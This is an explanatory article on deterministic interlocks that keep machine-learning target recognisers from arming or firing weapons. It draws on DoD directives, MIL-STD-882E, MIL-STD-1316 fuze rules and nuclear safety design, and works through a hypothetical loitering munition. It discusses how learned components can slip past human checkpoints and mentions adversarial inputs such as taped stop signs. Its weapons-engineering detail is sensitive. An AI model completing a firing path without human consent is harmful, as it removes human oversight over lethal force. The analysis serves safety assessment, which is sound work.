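# Deterministic interlocks around machine-learning components in weapons

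## What it means to keep machine learning out of the firing path

Deterministic interlocks are safety devices and rules, simple enough for an engineer to inspect completely, that stop a machine from acting until a stated condition holds. Weapons have carried such devices for decades. A newer proposal applies them to weapons in which machine-learning software looks for targets and recommends them. Nobody can inspect a neural network the way an engineer inspects a switch design, so interlocks that contain no machine learning control whether the weapon can arm or fire. An assessor deciding whether to accept such a weapon has to work out which dangers the interlocks remove, which they leave in place, and how much they reduce the weapon's usefulness.

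### Nominating, arming and firing

A learned component is software that engineers train on data instead of programming with explicit rules. In a weapon it can detect an object, classify it as a truck or a tank, track it from frame to frame, and nominate it, which means proposing an attack on it. Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to run machine learning over drone video, does this kind of work. Its algorithms flag possible targets and people decide what to do about them, according to the American advocacy group ARI, whose 2026 paper urges Congress to require a human decision before autonomous attacks.

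The same paper contrasts this with older air-defence systems such as Aegis and Patriot. Those run on hand-written if-then rules, and after an accident engineers can trace why a given input led to a given output. A trained network offers no such trace, and its accuracy can fall steeply on scenes unlike its training data. Maven's vision software had learned from imagery of the American war in Afghanistan; when Russia invaded Ukraine it proved of little use there until its developers added satellite images of the new terrain. (ARI has this from a podcast interview, so it is an anecdote and not a measurement.)

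Nominating a target is a judgement about the world. Arming changes the weapon from a state in which it cannot detonate to one in which it can, and firing sets it off. The firing path is the chain of signals, energy and decisions that must complete before a weapon arms and fires. Official language tends to combine these steps. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, covers guided munitions capable of automated target selection as well as autonomous weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). "Engage" here includes both arming and firing, which is too coarse for an assessor.

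During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, the Army kept launchers on standby so that a person would have to take a deliberate step before any engagement. A tactical director later ordered units to bring their launchers to ready status. According to ARI, the director meant this only as preparation, but the change of status automatically triggered an engagement, and Patriot shot down a second friendly aircraft. The standby rule had not separated preparing from firing, although it appeared to.

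### What counts as an interlock, and what counts as deterministic

An interlock, such as the door switch on a microwave oven, blocks an action until a stated condition is met. People use "deterministic" loosely; here it means that the same input always gives the same output, by logic that someone can inspect in full. The second requirement matters more, because a neural network with frozen weights can meet the first but has no logic that anyone can read through and check. ARI describes neural networks as not deterministic, yet its own warning about adversaries who engineer deceptive inputs depends on outputs being reproducible.

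Keeping machine learning out of the firing path means that no output of a learned component can complete the path by itself. The output may still influence decisions in the path, since an operator who approves a nomination may rely heavily on it, and a wiring diagram does not show the extent of that influence.

Two different failures can follow. The weapon may go off when nobody meant it to, whether in its crate, on the aircraft or in a crash, or it may work as built and hit the wrong thing. The Pentagon's 2012 directive used the term "unintended engagements", and *Weapons Autonomy*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), quotes a list of causes from it that includes malfunctions, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. A malfunction can produce either failure, while a decoy produces only the second and does so even when every component is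 working properly.

### Why testing runs out

An assessor can test a weapon repeatedly to check for common failures, but this does not work for very rare ones, as a short calculation shows.

Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is no higher than *p*, the assessor needs a clean run so long that a system failing at rate *p* would have at most a 5% chance of producing it:

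(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small *p* gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*.

Supporting a claim that a system fails no more than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one failure occurs. A claim of one in a billion takes three billion failure-free trials, the figure that Thakkar and Ray (2026) derive for software in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester running one unit would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the wait would still be 114 years.

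These figures are also optimistic. They hold only if the tester draws trials from the conditions the system will meet, and for a weapon nobody knows those conditions in advance. The trials must also be independent, and a million video frames of forty trucks are probably closer to forty independent trials than to a million. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply this kind of model to classifiers in driverless cars and concede that independence is approximate at best, because successive classifications are often linked.

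Inspectable logic matters so much because proving part of a program correct can reduce the testing it needs. If an engineer can prove the program correct on every input except those in a small region, which arise with probability *w*, then only that region needs testing. Thakkar and Ray show that the number of clean trials falls in proportion, so with *w* at one in a million, the three billion trials shrink to three thousand. Their demonstrations use small integer programs, and even on those their tool reached an exact answer for only 59 of 126. A target recogniser is a much worse candidate, partly because of its size and partly because a proof needs a precise statement of the right answer, and there is no formula for "this truck is military".

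### The nuclear model

The alternative to counting failures is design-based assurance, which means arguing that a failure is very rare because of how the system is built. This approach is most developed in American nuclear weapons, whose designers adopted it after some frightening accidents.

In January 1961, a B-52 carrying two bombs broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina. One bomb had four safety mechanisms, and the breakup and fall damaged or activated three of them. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, a single switch still set to "safe" kept the firing signal from reaching the explosives. The conditions of the fall were similar enough to deliberate use to get past devices meant to distinguish the two.

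In a letter of 14 March 1968, Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for atomic energy, limited the probability of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions and one in a million per accident or exposure in abnormal ones. Both limits apply only before the weapon receives its pre-arm signal, the first of the signals that prepare it for use, so they concern detonations when nobody has ordered an attack. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) reproduces the letter.

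Nobody could have shown compliance by counting accidents or tests. The United States has recorded 32 accidents with nuclear weapons and no nuclear detonation. If those count as 32 clean trials, the formula above puts an upper bound of about 9% on the failure rate per accident, far above one in a million. Even that bound is too favorable, since in some of the early accidents the nuclear capsule was not in the bomb. Wolfgang estimates that verifying a one-in-a-million part would take tens or hundreds of thousands of specimens, which is more than anyone would ever build and still too few by the rule for clean trials. Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, calls it "impossible to test-in safety", partly because no number of destructive tests could cover the accidents that might happen.

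Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of these weapons, built their argument on three principles instead.

Isolation places the parts needed for detonation behind barriers and switches, away from any energy that could set them off. The weapon must still work when ordered to, so something must be able to open those barriers. Incompatibility means that the energy or information that opens them must be of a kind that nothing will duplicate by accident. Inoperability protects against accidents too violent for any barrier to withstand, by making a vital part fail permanently and predictably before the barriers do. Wolfgang compares this part to the small tube in a sprinkler head, which has to melt long before the steel around it. Designers also nest several such subsystems so that no single one has to meet the one-in-a-million standard alone.

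Of these, incompatibility matters most for machine learning. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (Spray and Cooper, 1993) compares the enabling signal to a route through a maze. The signal is a fixed sequence of simple events, sent one at a time to a mechanical switch called a strong link. Each correct event moves the switch forward one step, and one wrong event locks it in the safe state. Spray and Cooper did not assume that accidents behave randomly, because wiring and software can favour some patterns over others, so they chose sequences that these biases make less likely. The pattern is usually not secret, because an accident such as a fire cannot make use of that information. The cables and computers that carry the signal need no safety proof of their own, provided they never store the pattern and pass along only one event at a time. Under those conditions,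 a very safe system can include a complicated, poorly understood channel.

The one-in-a-billion figure is inferred from physics and construction, so it is only as good as the understanding behind it. Weaver, himself a Sandia engineer, says the approach supports such levels with only limited non-nuclear testing, but he also points out that most engineers of the 1950s and 1960s thought their designs were safe. Sandia later tested components in fires and found circuit boards and switches behaving in ways nobody had predicted. Safety devices also raised concerns about reliability. In the late 1950s, the Army resisted an extra switch on missile warheads because the switch itself could fail and stop a warhead from working when wanted.

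### What carries over to a weapon that chooses targets

The nuclear argument relies on some favourable facts. The hazard is physical, with energy reaching a place it should not. Doing nothing is safe, and accidents do not produce anything resembling the enabling signal.

An invented example helps show which of these survive. Suppose a loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits over an area before diving on a target, has a learned recogniser with an assumed 2% chance of nominating any civilian truck it views. If the munition views fifty civilian trucks, it will wrongly nominate one on average, and if the errors are independent, there is about a 64% chance of at least one wrong nomination. An error this common is easy to measure in testing, because a thousand civilian trucks would produce about twenty wrong nominations, but the measured rate would hold only for places like the test site.

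Most of the safety reasoning used for nuclear weapons also applies to preventing premature detonation of this munition. In storage and on the launcher, the munition is dangerous only if energy reaches the warhead, and it harms nobody there if it stays inert. Designers can also require an enabling signal that no crash or short circuit will imitate. The fuze rules for conventional weapons already work along similar lines.

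In the case of the civilian truck, the energy goes exactly where the designers meant it to go. The attack is a disaster because the truck is civilian, and no physical barrier can respond to that. Nor will any component fail predictably because the driver is a civilian, the way one melts at a known temperature. Isolation and inoperability can still keep the munition inert, but something else has to determine when to use them.

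Doing nothing remains safe for the people in the truck, but it may not be safe for soldiers who were counting on the munition. ARI calls for at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous attack, but exempts defensive systems that cannot wait that long. A loitering munition that does not attack still has to come down somewhere, and an armed dud in a village is a hazard, so its designers must build in a safe way to abort.

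The analogy with a strong link fails for the enabling signal. A strong link is safe because its surroundings cannot easily produce the pattern that opens it, but the recogniser produces nominations from its surroundings, using the shape, heat and movement of whatever drives past. By assumption, civilian trucks trigger a nomination 2% of the time. An enemy can also try to trigger one on purpose; ARI cites researchers who made an image recogniser misread a stop sign with a few pieces of tape. An assessor should therefore refuse any design that uses a nomination as the enabling signal.

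If the designers accept that and reserve the signal for the operator, it indicates, about as reliably as engineering can manage, that a person meant to attack. It doesn't indicate whether that person was right about the truck. If the operator trusts a wrong nomination and sends the signal, every interlock works correctly and the munition still destroys a civilian truck.

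## Sorting the hazards and deciding where the boundary runs

American weapon programmes use hazard analysis to look for such gaps before anyone builds the weapon. An assessor lists the system's functions, works out how each could hurt somebody, and decides how thoroughly engineers must check the software behind it. The procedure comes from *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's 2012 system safety standard, which added functional hazard analysis as a task, along with techniques for software.

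### From functions to rigour

The assessor starts with the loitering munition's functions, not its parts. The munition flies to an area and waits there. It nominates a truck as a target, shows the operator the nomination, follows the truck during the dive, and either arms and fires or aborts. For each function, the assessor asks what would happen if the munition performed it wrongly, at the wrong moment, or not at all.

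The next step is to rate each hazard's severity on the standard's scale, which runs from negligible to catastrophic. A hazard that could kill someone counts as catastrophic, however unlikely it is. Nearly every hazard on a munition is in that class, so the severity ratings do little to separate one hazard from another.

For hardware, the assessor would now combine severity with probability. For software, the failure rates involved are too low to measure by counting failures, so MIL-STD-882E replaces probability with a software control category, numbered from 1 to 5, which measures how freely the software acts. *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022) describes this use of categories as unique to the standard.

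Category 1 software controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can intervene before the harm occurs. Category 2 software also controls dangerous hardware but leaves time for an independent safeguard to act. Category 3 software can issue a command, but something else has to complete it, and the system must have redundant, independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. Category 4 software only supplies information that may influence an operator, and category 5 software does not affect safety.

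Severity and category together give a criticality index. The index determines the level of rigour, which is the list of analyses and tests that engineers must finish before the software counts as acceptably safe. If a failure could kill, software in categories 1 and 2 gets the strictest list, and software in category 3 gets the second strictest. The strictest list adds analysis of the code itself, as Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards explain in *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (2021).

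### Why the model has to lose some freedom

Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards, who work for the US Navy, have difficulty with code analysis. One common form is modified condition/decision coverage, which requires engineers to show through testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule might allow arming only if the munition is inside its area, its time has not run out and the operator has consented. Four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and one with each condition false in turn. An engineer can tell what the rule will do by reading it and checking the four results.

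A target recogniser has hardly any decisions of this kind to cover. Its code is mostly a loop that multiplies and adds, and its behaviour comes from a huge number of fitted values. A few pictures could exercise every line without showing anything about how it treats a civilian truck. Nagy and colleagues regard testing every possible input as theoretically possible for some designs but almost impossible in practice, even for small ones. A ten-by-ten image in which each pixel is either black or white has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, and a computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years.

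Engineers cannot check the model as strictly as its level of autonomy requires, so the Navy authors recommend giving it less autonomy. If designers require something other than the model to complete any dangerous command, the learned function drops to category 3 and code analysis is no longer required. The standard would also allow less checking if the hazard were less severe, but a munition needs a destructive warhead.

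This is good advice, but Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that category 3 is harder to reach with machine learning, since the learned system may be the only one that processes the data. Category 3 requires independent safeguards for each hazardous condition. An arming switch that protects the launch crew does not protect a civilian truck, because it permits arming against either kind of truck. The remaining safeguard is the operator, but if the operator sees only the recogniser's cropped picture and label, there is still only one source of information. The assessor therefore has to assign a category for each hazard separately. The same recogniser can be in category 3 for an unwanted detonation and in category 1 or 2 for an attack on the wrong truck.

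Even in category 3, the list includes analysis of the software's design. The Navy paper raises the open question of what it would mean to analyse the architecture, design or code of a neural network when its developers have a limited understanding of how it works.

The category can also change during a single flight. While the munition circles, the recogniser proposes targets and the operator decides whether to attack. Once the operator consents and the munition dives, the learned tracker steers it. If the tracker slips from the approved truck to a bus alongside, no further command is needed, because the conditions for arming are already met. The tracker is in category 2 if the radio link works and there is enough time to abort. Otherwise it is in category 1 for the few most critical seconds of the flight. A block diagram with a box marked "operator approval" can easily hide this change.

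The Navy paper's worked example has the same weakness. Two robots carry hazardous packages to one recipient, and delivery to the wrong person counts as catastrophic. Each robot follows satellite-navigation waypoints until a separate switching function hands control to a neural network, which uses image recognition to steer the last stretch. The switch determines when the network takes over, but not whom the robot then approaches. A learned planning tool generates the waypoints, and a reviewer who looked only at the robots would miss it.

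### The deterministic checkpoint

The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) recommends 36 precepts for unmanned systems. A programme that departs from one should record its reasons and get the responsible official to approve the added risk. For AI whose behaviour engineers cannot predict, the guide coins the term "deterministic checkpoint", meaning a point at which a "control entity" may review what the AI plans to do and then approve it or step in.

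A checkpoint can be either a runtime monitor, which is a simple, checked program that watches a complex one, or a person in the loop. The guide's safety case for checkpoints rests on engineers being able to verify deterministic software. That reasoning does not extend to an operator, who may approve a picture one day and reject the same picture the next. If a design document promises a deterministic checkpoint before weapon release, the assessor has to ask whether the checkpoint is a program or a person.

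Approving and stepping in also differ when nobody responds. An attack that needs approval does not proceed, but it goes ahead if the control entity can only step in to stop it. An interlock has to block by default, so a checkpoint that only offers a chance to object is not an interlock.

The control entity need not be a person, either. It may be software, whereas the guide reserves the term "command entity" for a human in authority who can authorise a control entity and revoke that authority. Under the precept on consent, weapons should fire only with human consent, "or with control entity consent in conjunction with preconfigured criteria" that the operator has set or verified. A weapon can therefore satisfy the precept by firing on a program's approval, hours after anyone last looked at the criteria. That program could be a second neural network, since the definition of a control entity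 does not exclude one. An assessor who wants the consenting software to be inspectable will have to require that separately.

Another precept confines autonomy to "targets that have been predefined by an authorized human". How much this restricts a weapon depends on how narrowly the target is defined. If a commander predefines one parked missile launcher at a known position, a simple program can compare coordinates. If the commander predefines any military truck in a valley, the learned recogniser has to decide whether each truck is military, so the commander chooses the category and the recogniser picks the individual trucks. The guide counts advance approval of target sets as one form of human-in-the-loop operation, so a weapon can meet that description even if nobody looked at the truck it attacks.

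The guide is more concrete about functions that no human can supervise in real time. It recommends considering checkpoints that keep these functions within bounds on duration, space and the vehicle's motion, all of which instruments can measure. It does not list the target's identity among the bounds.

### Sorting the example munition

Engineers often trace accidents with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to one. A conservative convention is to assign software a failure probability of 1 unless analysis supports a lower figure. The example recogniser's 2% error rate would be weak support for a lower figure away from the test site, so the assessor can assume that every nomination is wrong and check what would still prevent a death.

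| Function | Hazard | Can the learned component cause it? | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage, carriage and launch | The warhead detonates among its own crew | No, if it cannot supply arming energy or the enabling signal | The arming interlock |
| Waiting over the area | The munition follows a truck out of its assigned area | Yes | An area limit in separate, inspectable software |
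| Nominating | The munition proposes an attack on a civilian truck | Yes | Nothing at this step |
| Obtaining consent | The operator approves a civilian truck | Yes, through what it shows the operator | Vetoes for friendly forces and protected places, in the cases they cover |
| Following the approved truck | The tracker shifts to another vehicle | Yes | An abort by the operator, if time and the radio link allow; the area limit catches only large errors |
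| Arming and firing | The warhead arms without consent | No, if only the operator's signal can open the arming interlock | The arming interlock |
| Aborting | The munition comes down armed | Only if the abort depends on its output | A fixed rule that returns the warhead to a safe state |

Both "no" answers depend on how the designers build the munition. If the recogniser runs on the same processor as the arming logic, a fault in one may corrupt the other, so the guide calls for physical and functional partitioning of safety-significant software. It also advises crews to load and energise weapons as late as possible, which shortens the time in which such a fault could matter.

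In the guide, a safe state depends on the phase of the mission. An armed weapon is unsafe in a depot, but the guide counts it as safe during an attack, "except to the enemy". That exception is reasonable when the target really is the enemy, but in the rows for nominating, consent and tracking, the target's identity is in doubt.

So the assessor can draw a firm boundary around arming and firing, and a fairly firm one around area and time. The boundary around the choice of target is only partial. It consists of the operator and whatever vetoes the designers can build, so calling the whole munition "interlocked" would hide that this boundary is weaker than the others.

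### What American policy requires

The guide is only advice; the governing policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Pentagon revised it in January 2023 but left its core unchanged, as Garamone reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, realistic tests, and limits on the time and area of engagements. Above all, it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve each attack, and the directive does not specify how much of the firing path a learned component may occupy.

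The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, ordered a new edition within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has met the deadline. No new text had been made public by the start of December 2026, so the 2023 edition is still the one to work from.

The memorandum gives some idea of what the update must fit. It calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". That is a looser standard than an interlock, which has to prevent the error beforehand. An operator who sees a munition diving on the wrong truck may have no time to correct anything.

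Congress has focused more on organisation than on engineering. Section 917 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line and authority over operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In October 2026, only the Senate's version of the bill contained this section. Testing could become less independent if the command that promotes these weapons also tests them, particularly as the Army wants to speed up fielding of what it calls autonomous fires by fiscal 2028. Another provision, summarised by the policy database AGORA, would require the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of granting a waiver of the directive, with the reasons and the expected duration.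 This would give Congress a record of the waivers but would not limit them.

### Whether a model in a data centre is outside the weapon

Companies that sell AI to the military also set boundaries on its use. OpenAI's national security principles of July 2026 allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This restriction is contractual, so it doesn't block any use until someone enforces it.

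A vendor might instead argue that a model that runs only in the cloud, on servers in a distant data centre, is never aboard a weapon and so cannot be part of one. This argument has some merit, because a munition in its final dive cannot count on a radio link to a data centre. Cloud-only hosting therefore makes it hard for the model to do the steering that puts the example tracker in category 1.

A model can select a target, however, without being on board the weapon. Suppose a cloud model picks a truck from drone video and a network loads the coordinates into a waiting munition, which flies there and detonates. The model has selected the target without human review. If the recogniser is instead inside the munition but only the operator's signal can open the arming interlock, the recogniser cannot complete the firing path. The hazard depends on what a model's output can trigger without human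 action, which the computer's location does not determine.

*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly argues from a regulatory perspective that the software that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a hosted targeting model is already inside the boundary.

An American strike in Iran in February 2026 shows why software used before launch deserves this attention. The strike hit a girls' school that the United States had mistaken for a military target and killed more than 100 people, according to the Hindustan Times' *U.S. Was Unprepared for Drone Warfare, Pentagon's Emil Michael Says*. Planners had used an AI targeting system, but the government has not released the findings of its investigation, so it isn't publicly known whether the AI contributed to the mistake. Emil Michael,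 the Pentagon's technology chief, declined to comment on the strike but said target development currently relies less on AI than on intelligence reports and other human-led work.

An assessor cannot count a cloud vendor's ability to refuse requests or shut off access to a model as an interlock. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no commercial entity can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or prevent its use. The assessor therefore has to look for an interlock in equipment that the military itself controls.

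## Building an arming chain that machine learning cannot complete

The military already controls an interlock of this kind on almost every munition. It is the fuze, which determines when the warhead can detonate. American fuzes follow the design standard MIL-STD-1316, and most of its rules predate any target recogniser. These rules keep machine learning out of arming fairly well, but only up to a certain point in the flight.

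The current edition is the U.S. Military's *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017). Work on revision G has started, according to *Joint Standardization Board Fuze / Initiation Systems* (Ostar-Exel and Picinic, 2026), a status report from the Army office that manages fuzes. The wording below comes from the previous edition, as reprinted in Integrated Publishing's *MIL-STD-1316E*. Army briefings show that its main rules remain in revision F.

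### What a fuze has to sense

Most First World War fuzes had one safety mechanism, and their warheads tended to go off by accident. *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024) recounts that Second World War fuzes introduced the rule that arming requires two independent environments. Redington, who works in the Army's fuze division, says that most fuze safety rules exist because soldiers and civilians died.

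An environment here means a physical condition that acts on the munition, such as acceleration or spin. The standard requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent unintended arming by itself and each released by a different environment. At least one feature must respond to something that happens after the munition starts to move, according to Integrated Publishing's text. Designers must also avoid relying on conditions that the fuze might meet earlier, in a truck or a warehouse. For example, firing an artillery shell accelerates it violently and the grooves in the barrel make it spin, while a shell that falls off a truck gets a jolt but hardly any spin.

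The Army Fuze Safety Review Board, a panel of experts that certifies fuzes before the Army fields them, does not normally treat two locks as independent if both respond to acceleration. The same goes for a pair that senses acceleration and velocity, because the board does not count those as different environments, as its chairman explains in *An Overview Of The U.S. Army Fuze Safety Review Board (AFSRB)* (Janow).

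The standard also limits how many fuzes may fail to prevent arming. Before anyone deliberately starts the arming sequence, the limit is one in a million. For a munition launched from a tube, it is one in ten thousand until the munition leaves the tube, and one in a thousand from then until safe separation, the distance at which an explosion no longer seriously threatens the launch crew. Redington gives the same figures for revision F.

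Checking the first limit by testing would require firing three million fuzes, which no programme will do. Engineers instead draw a fault tree and multiply the probabilities of failures that must happen together. If two features each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times.

The convention of assuming that software always fails becomes a useful shortcut here. Redington allows it for any branch of the tree that is too complicated to analyse, as long as something behind that branch fails rarely enough:

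P(premature detonation) = P(software demands it) × P(fuze permits it) = 1 × 10⁻⁶

Redington's example of such a branch is a software-controlled trigger, and a target recogniser can take the same place in the formula. The recogniser could signal for detonation every second while the munition sat in a depot, and the risk would still be one in a million. The risk stays that low only if the recogniser has no influence on the second factor.

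### How the rules already confine guidance software

That condition fails if software can make the fuze register a launch that has not happened. Janow's 2011 guidelines therefore recommend safety features that respond, where possible, to environments rather than events. An event is something that occurs in the munition, or a signal derived from it, such as the control surfaces unfolding, the cable to the launcher disconnecting, or the guidance computer reporting "good guidance". A faulty computer can report good guidance while the munition is still in its crate, but it cannot produce an environment such as launch acceleration.

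The example munition's learned tracker reports when it has locked on to a truck. That report is a good-guidance signal, so the board's rule excludes it as an arming condition, even though the rule does not mention machine learning.

The guidelines also restrict how sensor data reaches the fuze. Fuzes and guidance systems both use accelerometers, so designers may want them to share one. Janow allows raw readings to pass through the guidance computer to the fuze only if the computer does not modify them. If the computer processes them, it becomes safety critical and must be certified, which Janow calls expensive and cumbersome. He adds that processing the raw data inside the fuze costs little, so designers have no strong reason to do it elsewhere.

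*Take the Fuze Safety Design Quiz, Part I* (Lalbahadur, 2018) describes a guidance processor that confirms an accelerometer has sensed ten times the force of gravity for eight seconds after the launch signal. The quiz presents this as an invalid arming environment, even though a crate is very unlikely to experience anything similar. The problem under the 2011 guidelines is that the fuze receives the processor's conclusion about the acceleration instead of the accelerometer's readings.

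Revision F was expected to go further. *New Design Safety Requirements of MIL-STD-1316F* (Janow, 2012), a preview given five years before the revision was published, describes a requirement that the control of safety features be functionally isolated from everything else in the munition. Any software that designers cannot isolate counts as part of the fuze and must meet the whole standard. If a neural network cleaned up the accelerometer signal on its way to the fuze, its developers would have to give the review board an analysis showing that no weakness in the network could defeat a safety feature. They are unlikely to manage that, for the same reasons that code analysis reveals so little about a recogniser.

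The rule about unmodified data has a gap. A computer that can pass on readings can usually also generate false ones, and the fuze may not be able to distinguish them. Nuclear designers solve this by never storing the pattern, but that does not work for an acceleration reading, which any flight computer might have in its memory. The board says it prefers separate sensors for the fuze and the guidance system. If the computer also runs a learned component, an assessor should require them.

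### A ban on AI control, and two separate messages

The Department of Defense guide to unmanned systems has a precept on unintended firing that covers explosives, bomb racks, rocket motor ignition and other sources of dangerous energy. It states that these subsystems "cannot be controlled by AI functionality". It refers designers to MIL-STD-1316F and to *MIL-STD-1901 Revision A* (2002), the companion standard for igniting rocket and missile motors, which can kill the crew if they light on the launcher, even if the warhead does not detonate.

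That is strong language for a document that only recommends. Most of the design precepts used "shall" in a draft that Fornoff (2018) showed to the fuze industry in *Unmanned System Safety Precepts*, but the published versions use "should".

The word "controlled" is also open to argument. A vendor might say that a neural network that sends an arm command does not control the fuze, because the fuze checks the command and can refuse it. The guide lets a software control entity consent to an attack, so on this reading a network could send the command and the ban would cover very little. The assessor needs a stricter test, under which a network controls arming or firing if its output, added to conditions already met, is enough to arm or fire the weapon.

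The guide also calls for separate arming and firing messages, each resulting from a separate action by the controller. The weapon should respond only to messages that carry its own identifier, and it must confirm that they came in the right order. A single bumped switch or corrupted message then does nothing. The guide's example is smoke grenades on ground robots, which take several actions to fire so that an accidental touch will not set them off.

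The sentence "both messages should not originate within the UxS launching platform" (UxS means unmanned system) is also ambiguous. It could mean that neither message may come from the platform, or only that the platform may not send both. The second reading is probably the intended one, and it is enough to stop one faulty computer from completing the sequence by itself. However, it also lets an on-board program send one of the two messages. For a loitering munition, which combines drone and warhead, the assessor can treat the munition itself as the platform.

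Two messages protect against slips, but not against an operator's mistake about the truck.

### From the crate to the dive

Suppose the example munition launches from a tube, and its fuze senses first the push out of the tube and then the pressure of the airflow in flight. In the crate, both safety features are locked and the one-in-a-million limit applies. Dropping the crate might imitate the push but not the sustained airflow. The recogniser has no power and no connection to the fuze, so how often it confuses civilian trucks with military ones makes no difference.

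The first safety feature releases when the fuze senses the push of launch. If the munition then jams in the tube, the second feature still prevents arming. Airflow releases the second feature as the munition climbs, and an arming delay then protects the crew until the munition is a safe distance away.

Lalbahadur quotes Revision F's cautious definition of "armed". A fuze that relies on a movable barrier counts as armed once the barrier would let a detonation through in at least 0.5% of cases, so designers cannot describe a half-open barrier as safe.

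Janow defines safe separation as the distance at which the crew has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being hit by a fragment that is only 50% likely to break bare skin. This is generous protection, but it is for the launch crew. The standard's calculated failure rate applies only until safe separation, or until friendly forces and equipment no longer need protection. According to Redington, a separate Army board considers wider questions, such as unexploded munitions and danger to people under the flight path.

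The munition is clear of its crew within seconds, but it may then circle for half an hour. An ordinary fuze could arm as soon as the crew was safe and stay armed the whole time. Command arming is a better model. The Army developed it for shells that burst in the air, often after passing over friendly troops. Janow prefers a version in which the launch environments only make arming possible, and the fuze arms on a later command near the burst point. A munition designed this way circles unarmed until the operator sends the arm message.

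The operator's message removes the last protection. By the time the munition dives, it has been through a genuine launch, is far from its crew, and has received both messages in the right order. Every arming condition is met, whether it is diving at a tank or a school bus.

In Redington's formula, the chance that the fuze would permit a detonation was one in a million in the depot. In the dive it is close to one, because a fuze that often failed at this stage would make the weapon useless. The chance of destroying a civilian truck is now roughly the chance that the munition is heading for one, and the fuze no longer affects it.

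### When the operator cannot send a message

The two-message rule is harder to apply to a munition that loses its radio link, because the rule depends on somebody being able to send the messages. The guide's default is for the system to revert to a safe state after a set period of unexpected silence. A munition that aborts in this way clearly complies, whatever the military consequences.

Designers can make two arguments for letting the munition continue after the link fails. The first is that the operator sent both messages before the failure, and the munition is only carrying them out. The guide recommends considering a time of validity for safety-significant commands, so the authority to fire could expire after, say, ninety seconds. Relying on the earlier messages is reasonable if the operator approved a particular truck and the munition was already diving at it.

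Under the other argument, the launch itself counts as consent. The guide accepts this in principle, stating that the launch sequence "can be considered a checkpoint and thus authorization to engage/fire", subject to the preset criteria in its precept on consent. These can include a location, a time or an event. The operator would send the arm message at launch, and an on-board program would supply the fire message once the criteria were met. The looser reading of the guide's awkward sentence allows this.

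If a nomination by the recogniser counts as an event, the recogniser supplies the last missing condition and fires the weapon, which the ban on AI control was supposed to prevent. The assessor should accept only criteria that ordinary instruments can measure, such as a clock reading, a position or contact with an object.

Even those criteria may not be enough. Suppose the munition may fire only inside a two-kilometre square, within twenty minutes of launch, and on impact. A simple program checks all three conditions, and no wire runs from the recogniser to the fuze. But the recogniser picks a truck and steers the munition into it, and the impact meets the last condition. By the test suggested above, the recogniser controls firing, because its steering commands and the conditions already met are enough to set off the warhead. A reviewer could miss this in the wiring diagram because the last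 link in the chain is the collision.

If the operator approved one truck before the link failed, the munition has the same problem for a much shorter time, because its tracker can still switch to another vehicle by mistake. Of these designs, only an automatic abort prevents the learned software from completing the firing path after the link fails. If a programme chooses another design, the assessor should record that it depends on the recogniser or tracker being right, and should not describe the fuze as a safeguard against a wrong target.

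### Drones with hardly any launch to sense

The methods described so far assume that the fuze can detect launch. A quadcopter may take off about as gently as a soldier lifts it out of its case, so its fuze has little to distinguish flying from carrying. Under the standard, designers should avoid stimuli that the fuze could encounter before launch, which rules out most of the stimuli available on a slow electric drone.

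Designers might use two exceptions. First, the standard lets the act of launching count as an environment if its signal "irreversibly commits the munition to complete the launch cycle". This suits a missile, whose launch cannot be reversed once its motor is burning, but it poorly fits a quadcopter, whose operator can cut the power a metre off the ground. Second, Janow's guidelines accept events when a second environment is very difficult to sense, provided that further logic, such as a time window, restricts them.

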